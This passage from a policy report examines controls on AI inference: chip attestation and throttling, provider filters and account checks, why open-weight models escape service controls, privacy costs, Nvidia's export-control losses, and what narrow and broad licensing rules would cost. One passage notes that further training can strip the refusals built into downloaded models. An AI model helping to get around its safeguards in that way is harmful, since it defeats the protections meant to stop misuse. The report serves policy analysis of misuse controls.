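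If decoding were the bottleneck, an 80 percent cut in decode speed would stretch the median attack on the Zero Energy network from 15.4 hours to about 77, giving defenders more time. But the same cut would slow a hospital's model just as much, and Ma, Forzani and colleagues leave it to others to decide when to trigger it. They suggest that either a classifier on the chip or a trusted authority with a cryptographic key could trigger it.

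### Reading the request

The only direct way to learn what a workload is for is to examine its requests and replies. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave aside which workloads to allow, and most of the hardware designs don't cover it either. Model providers already run filters that check text for signs of misuse, and they train their models to refuse some requests.

Filters work best when the text itself is the problem, as with instructions for making a nerve agent. They are less useful in hacking, where attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A request to find flaws in software doesn't reveal whether the person asking owns it, so the provider has to consider who the customer is, what else they have asked for and whether they can show they have permission. Even a company that can read everything therefore relies partly on an end-user control, much as BIS did when it could not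 tell what a computer would be used for.

In April 2026, Anthropic openly restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A staged release gives defenders a head start without requiring anyone to judge each request correctly, but the head start lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable model with fewer restrictions.

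### Who is in a position to notice

Different companies have very different views of the same deployment:

| Company | What it normally knows | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Who bought the chips and, with location checks, roughly where they are | Refuse further sales and support |
| Cloud provider that rents out chips | Who pays, how many chips they rent, and their power use and network traffic | End the rental |
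| Model provider | The customer's account, requests, replies and token use | Refuse requests, or limit or close the account |

A cloud provider could technically read more than this, because requests and weights normally sit unencrypted in its computers' memory. The protected hardware used for attestation removes that ability, so the same technology that can prove to a regulator which model is running can also prevent the provider from seeing how its customer uses the model.

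When individuals or gangs misuse a closed model, its provider is best placed to notice. The provider can act within seconds, whereas a chipmaker can only refuse the next order. But the checks on ordinary accounts are light. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's usage tiers depend on how much a customer has paid, and that the highest requires $1,000. The group that planned to spend $500,000 on attacks could easily afford that.

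Limits on how fast an account can use a model are fairly generous too. Anthropic's Tier 4 accounts can submit up to 10 million tokens a minute. Reading two billion messages a day, as in the surveillance example, would take about 14 such accounts. An intelligence agency probably wouldn't send intercepted messages to a foreign company, but the figure shows that these limits mainly protect the provider's capacity.

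A developer that runs its own agents both owns the chips and provides the model, so it can monitor everything, while outsiders depend on what it chooses to tell them. Network taps or a throttle controlled by an outside authority would be more useful here than in most cases, because the chips are in a few known buildings and domestic law could require both measures.

### How ready are the controls?

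*Beyond Training* is the broadest assessment of controls on inference so far. Ansari lists 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates the readiness of each from "currently deployable" to "speculative", based on published research and the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Rating | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Token counts, account identity, output filters, rate limits |
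| Near-term, roughly 2 to 3 years | 2 | Attestation of inference, logs of which parts of a model handled a request |
| Requires research, roughly 5 to 10 years | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs, certificates for each output |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

"Currently deployable" means only that at least one major provider sells or uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, reporting safety test results counts as deployable, although the developer writes the report and nobody else can verify it.

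Ansari assigned all the ratings, and a second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms. They agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, with the second rater more cautious both times. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, is 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Without partial credit, kappa is 0.53. With only seven items, either figure could easily have been quite different. The second person rated only readiness, so the check didn't cover Ansari's separate judgements about how well each mechanism would work against different opponents.

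Those judgements matter more for dangerous deployments. Ansari considers opponents with low, medium and high capability in four roles: the developer of a model, the deployer who runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it.

| Opponent | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with low capability | 13 |
| User with medium capability | 6 |
| User with high capability | 3 |
| State-level deployer | 0 |

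Against the state-level deployer, Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective: attestation, cryptographic signing of a model's actions, and rate limits. The result doesn't depend much on one person's scoring, because nearly all the mechanisms need an honest platform, and a state with its own chips and weights can run its own platform. Even the partly effective rating for rate limits seems generous, because an agency that reads messages in its own data centre doesn't use a commercial platform.

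Most of the mechanisms are designed for danger that comes from someone further down the chain, so they don't apply when the developer is the opponent. The taxonomy is therefore little help with a company running a million of its own agents.

Ansari concludes that controls on services complement controls on hardware. Some service controls depend directly on hardware. For instance, a promise to process requests only in Europe is hard to verify without knowing where the chips are. The two kinds of control also suit different opponents. Account checks and filters can stop a gang that needs too few chips to be covered by any hardware rule. Limits on hardware can at least reduce the scale of a state's programme, which account checks would not affect.

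### Why the controls lapse for open-weight models

Both kinds of control can fail when someone downloads a capable open-weight model. The user has no account to close, and no company filters the requests. The downloaded model still has the refusals its developer trained into it, but *Beyond Training* cites research showing that further training can remove them. The user can do that training on rented chips or hire someone else to do it.

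If the user runs the model on a cloud company's hosted service, the company can apply its own filters and close the account. If they rent bare chips, the company can check who they are but normally doesn't examine what they ask the model. If they use a home computer or a privately owned server, nobody is in a position to check their identity or filter their requests.

Service controls therefore mainly delay attackers. When the UK's AI Security Institute measured the gap, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. During those months, an attacker who wants the best model has to get past its provider's controls. After that, the attacker can privately run an open-weight model with similar hacking ability, and a small gang needs too few chips for hardware controls to stop it.

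### The privacy cost

Inspecting requests reveals much more about people than inspecting chips does. People ask chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and their marriages, and companies give them confidential documents. *Beyond Training* argues that monitoring each request is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear how much of this monitoring existing privacy laws would allow.

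Providers already keep some of this material. Ansari reports that OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though approved customers can opt out. Google logs requests and replies for 60 days for certain advanced models on its platform, including Claude Mythos, whatever the model's developer does. A rule that required longer storage or gave officials access would help investigators connect an attack to a customer. It would also create a large collection of private conversations that hackers could steal and governments could misuse. A state that wanted to read its citizens' messages might find demanding these logs easier than building its own system.

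When misuse is rare, a filter raises more false alarms for each real case it finds. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, of which one in a million is seriously harmful. A filter that catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would find 950 real cases and a million false ones. Staff would have to read about 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. They could concentrate on accounts that the filter flagged repeatedly, but then they would probably miss someone who needed only one good answer.

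Technology could reduce the exposure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that customers could use protected hardware to prove specific facts about their work without revealing their code or data. For example, a provider might run an approved filter inside the protected hardware and release only the requests the filter flagged. Cankaya and colleagues' design also keeps the original text from the verifier. But someone would still have to write the filter and decide what counted as dangerous, and outsiders would find it harder to spot the filter's mistakes.

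Checks on chips intrude much less on privacy because they reveal so little about what people are doing. A government could limit the number of agents a company runs with meters, attestation and throttling, without reading anyone's requests. But to tell the intruder from the two customers with the same software, it would need to read the requests, know who the customers are and use a good deal of judgement.

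## What would the controls cost, and who would pay?

Distinguishing intruders from legitimate customers takes staff and money, and a rule that blocks sales also costs the seller revenue. The most reliable figures are for Nvidia, which has to report large losses to its investors. There is much less evidence about the costs to cloud companies, ordinary users and other countries.

### What the H20 restriction cost Nvidia

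When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia already had H20s in stock and had committed to buying supplies for more. It took a $4.5 billion charge for the stock and the commitments in the quarter that ended on 27 April (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

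Adding these amounts would overstate the loss. The charge is money that Nvidia had spent or promised to spend, while the $2.5 billion and $8 billion are revenue, from which Nvidia would have had to pay to make the chips. After tax, the charge cut the quarter's profit by about $3.7 billion, or 16 percent. The $8 billion is Nvidia's own estimate of lost sales, but it is plausible because H20 sales and unshipped orders in the previous quarter came to $7.1 billion.

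Jander (2025), in *NVIDIA Posts Solid Results Despite China Ban*, reported that Nvidia's managers believed the market they had lost in China was worth $50 billion. That estimate covers everything Nvidia might have competed for there, not just what it would have sold. At $8 billion a quarter, H20 sales would have come to $32 billion a year.

The Chinese government may have caused some of Nvidia's later losses in China. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 by October 2025, apparently to help domestic chipmakers. In November 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming none would come from data-centre computing chips sold to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). By then, US rules had allowed case-by-case approval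 of H200 sales for ten months.

### Can Nvidia sell the chips to someone else?

A blocked sale is a net loss only if no other customer takes the chip:

net lost revenue = blocked sales − extra sales to other customers

If a rule blocks $10 billion of sales and Nvidia sells $8 billion more elsewhere, it loses $2 billion in sales. Lost H20 sales were harder to offset because Nvidia had designed the chip mainly for China and had little use for the finished stock. But the factories that would have made more H20s could make other chips instead. IFP points out that Nvidia's cheaper chips compete with its better ones for the same memory, advanced manufacturing capacity and packaging.

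How much Nvidia loses from a ban on selling chips to China depends on whether its suppliers can expand production. If they can make extra chips for China without making fewer for anyone else, a ban costs Nvidia all those extra sales. If they can't, every chip sold to China is one that another customer doesn't get, so a ban mostly changes who receives the chips. In that case, American cloud companies gain because they get more chips or get them sooner.

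Nvidia's recent results are consistent with a chip shortage. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, rose from 73.4 to 74.8 percent, so Nvidia doesn't seem to have cut prices to find other buyers.

Nvidia might have grown even faster with Chinese customers, so that growth doesn't prove that it lost nothing. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, which suggests that output can expand if suppliers have time and firm orders. The scarcity argument is therefore strongest over a few months. Over several years, Chinese orders might have helped pay for additional factories, and Nvidia would not recover those sales elsewhere.

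The US government built the scarcity argument into its terms for selling H200s to China. Under the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters must certify that a sale won't delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve those customers. If the certification is accurate, refusing the sale would not increase American supply, and Nvidia would lose the revenue unless a customer in a third country wanted the chips.

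### Data centres that signed Chinese customers

The November 2026 rule shifted more of the cost to companies that rent out chips. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had received instructions to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Nanos and colleagues added that data centres with Chinese customers were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

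The most specific estimate of the damage is $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. It comes from AIAIAI.FYI, which attributes it to the SemiAnalysis article by Nanos and colleagues. AIAIAI.FYI doesn't list the contracts, explain the method or separate delays from cancellations. If the figure includes multi-year rental contracts, the loss in any one year is much smaller.

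Nanos and colleagues derived their $11 billion figure from trade statistics. It measures server shipments, not cancelled rentals, so it does not confirm the earlier number.

Some of the disruption may be temporary. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. Operators can apply for licences, and the rule gave some shipments already on their way until 21 December to arrive. But at the rental price of $3 an hour assumed earlier, an operator whose 1,000 accelerators sit idle during a 90-day wait would lose about $6.5 million. It would lose less if accelerators were scarce enough for it to find other customers quickly.

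The new licence requirement for five countries exempts American companies, which puts their local competitors at a disadvantage. It may therefore help American cloud companies abroad even as it reduces American chipmakers' sales. Malaysian hospitals and banks that rent from a local provider may have to wait, pay more or switch to an American one.

Governments in these countries also risk penalties from BIS, which says it will consider import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion. A country could avoid those penalties by inspecting its own data centres, but it would then pay to enforce an American rule.

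Allied countries complain instead that the rules keep changing. In *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*, a post for a European trade-policy think tank, Wu argues that sudden reversals in American policy raise compliance risks for equipment makers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Wu also expects European companies that depend on Nvidia, such as SAP and Bosch, to look for other suppliers. The post gives no figures for either cost.

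### The official estimate of the paperwork

The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes estimates of how long its forms take. For the January 2026 rule, it expected 100 more licence applications a year, at 29.7 minutes each, and a total increase of 28.3 hours. The numbers don't quite match, because 100 applications at that rate would take 49.5 hours. By either total, one employee could do the work in less than two weeks.

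The estimate covers little besides filling in the application. It leaves out the work of compiling sales figures and lists of remote users and of arranging laboratory tests. BIS allowed only a "minimal" increase for reporting the test results. It prepared no analysis of the burden on small businesses, because the law doesn't require one for this kind of rule.

Counting applications can also make a strict rule look cheaper than it is. BIS expected 100 more applications under the new policy because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. The previous policy presumed that BIS would refuse, so many companies didn't apply, and they lost the sale even though they spent less on paperwork.

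Larger companies also have to build permanent compliance departments. Nvidia set up a standing board committee on national security and export controls in November 2026, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. A Beijing analyst told the newspaper that the committee might lead Nvidia to restrict itself more than necessary. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but compliance officers do have a reason to be overcautious, since they may be investigated for approving a bad sale but probably won't be for turning away a lawful customer.

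The government's direct enforcement costs, which taxpayers pay, are small compared with chipmakers' lost sales. BIS spent $55 million on export enforcement in 2025, around half a percent of what Nvidia said it would lose in H20 sales over two quarters. Doubling that spending would make economic sense if better enforcement allowed the government to restrict fewer lawful sales.

### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

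The controls might also cost American companies sales later by strengthening their Chinese competitors. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei and its Chinese rivals, which can spend the money on better chips. Chinese programmers also learn to use Huawei's software, and Huawei may eventually compete with Nvidia abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, warned that broad controls would encourage customers around the world to design products without American technology.

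As evidence, Wu says that earlier sanctions accelerated chip design at HiSilicon, Huawei's design company, and work on manufacturing and packaging at SMIC. They also encouraged the use of RISC-V, a free design standard for processors. These examples show that Chinese companies made progress under sanctions, but not how much progress they would have made otherwise.

IFP argues that extra demand does little for Huawei because the company can't make enough chips for the customers it already has. It cites estimates that only 5 to 20 percent of the AI chips Huawei produces work, compared with a likely 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Every Huawei AI chip that investigators were known to have opened by October 2025 contained a processor made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled.

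IFP also doubts that American sales would reduce demand for Huawei's chips much, because Beijing can create that demand by restricting imports, as with its ban on buying H20s. Wu partly agrees, writing that China's progress depends less on foreign supply than on state support. If so, China's chipmakers would progress at about the same pace whether the US sold China more chips or withheld them.

But Huawei's output has grown faster than the forecasts IFP collected, which put its 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. Epoch AI's later estimate is 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 260,000 B300s by total processing performance (TPP). Much of that growth relied on foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, so it is weak evidence that Chinese factories have caught up.

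Huawei's recent price rises fit both arguments. They suggest that customers want more chips than Huawei can make, as IFP claims. They also give the company more money for research and new production lines. The lost market should matter more once Chinese factories can make enough memory, because Huawei could then make more chips to meet additional demand. A control on chip sales is therefore less likely to strengthen Huawei while the controls on manufacturing equipment hold.

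### Why the AI Diffusion Rule failed

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest case of a government limiting what a control covers because of cost. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule in January 2025, it said the rule would address only the most serious risks and leave most AI technology alone. The Semiconductor Industry Association said this was incorrect because the rule applied to ordinary computing products, including some for consumers, "regardless of use case or cluster size".

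The rule sorted countries into three tiers. A small group of close allies had the easiest access, and countries already under chip restrictions stayed restricted. Each country in between, including NATO members such as Poland, was capped at 790 million TPP. That is about 14,600 B300s or 50,000 H100s, fewer than the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. India and Luxembourg had the same cap. The association warned that a single large cloud company could use up a country's allowance.

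The complaint about cluster size was exaggerated, because the rule had an exception for small buyers. A customer outside the restricted countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. But this allowance would have covered fewer chips as chips became more powerful. The TPP of some association members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years, and the same allowance already covers only about 500 B300s.

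The caps could also count the same chip more than once. Chips pass through factories in several countries before they are usable, and the association calculated that each movement would use up part of a national cap. Countries that packaged chips for others might have reached their caps without gaining any computing power.

According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American partners and allies. The withdrawal shows that the expected costs were politically unacceptable, but not that they exceeded the benefits, because the rule never operated and nobody could measure its costs or benefits.

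The rule that replaced it in November 2026 is much narrower. BIS justifies exempting recommender systems on security grounds, but the exemption also removes a large commercial use from licensing. Recommender systems are fairly easy to exempt because they are a distinct kind of software, unlike a hospital's chatbot.

### A narrow rule and a broad one

Most inference serves ordinary business, such as answering customers, writing software and summarising documents. If dangerous uses are rare, nearly everyone who has to fill in a form or wait for approval is a lawful user. Extending a rule to smaller deployments brings in many more of these users, while each careful check costs about the same.

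This comparison is a rough calculation, not a forecast. The narrow rule requires a check on every purchase, by any customer, for a site above the November 2026 limit of 12,000,000 TPP. The broad rule requires a check on every purchase of a server with data-centre accelerators. Both rules apply only outside the United States and China.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and about 18 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to countries other than those two. The same share of the 2026 total would be about 4 million H100-equivalents. The other figures are assumptions:

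- Large sites take four fifths of the chips, and each buys 10,000.
- The remaining 800,000 chips go to buyers who order 32 at a time, or four servers.
- Each chip costs $30,000, and a careful check with a site visit costs $50,000.

| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases to check each year | 320 | 25,320 |
| Total cost of checks | $16 million | $1.27 billion |
| Cost as a share of the buyer's hardware | 0.02 percent for a large site | 5 percent for four servers, 21 percent for one |
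| Visits, compared with the 1,500 that BIS made in 2023 | About a fifth as many | About 17 times as many |
| Dangers it could address | State programmes that need thousands of foreign chips | The same, plus hacking groups that buy a few servers |

The narrow rule covers four fifths of the chips for about 1 percent of the broad rule's cost. If large sites took only half of the chips, the narrow rule would cover 200 purchases and the broad rule about 62,700, an even wider gap. The result depends mainly on large buyers ordering far more chips at a time than small ones, which is probably a safe assumption.

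But the narrow rule does nothing about the hacking group in the earlier example, which needs 78 accelerators. The broad rule could catch the group if it bought ten new servers in its own name. It would still miss groups that used old chips, home computers or rented hardware, and renting is by far the easiest way to get 78 accelerators for three months.

To reach that group, a rule would also have to cover rentals, where the costs differ. Suppose a million customers rent servers in a year and 100 of them plan a serious attack. Automated identity checks at $10 per customer would cost $10 million. If the checks flagged 1 percent of customers, including half the attackers, investigators would have to examine 10,000 customers to find 50 attackers. At $1,000 per investigation, that would cost another $10 million, bringing the total to $20 million, or $400,000 for each attacker found.

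That may be a good price for stopping a campaign against hundreds of companies. It is also far cheaper than licensing every server, because a provider can automate identity checks and end a rental if it later discovers misuse. But 9,950 lawful customers would be investigated and lose some privacy, and the other 50 attackers would pass the checks. Expecting to catch half the attackers is also optimistic if they use stolen identities. If the checks caught only five, the cost would be $4 million per attacker caught.
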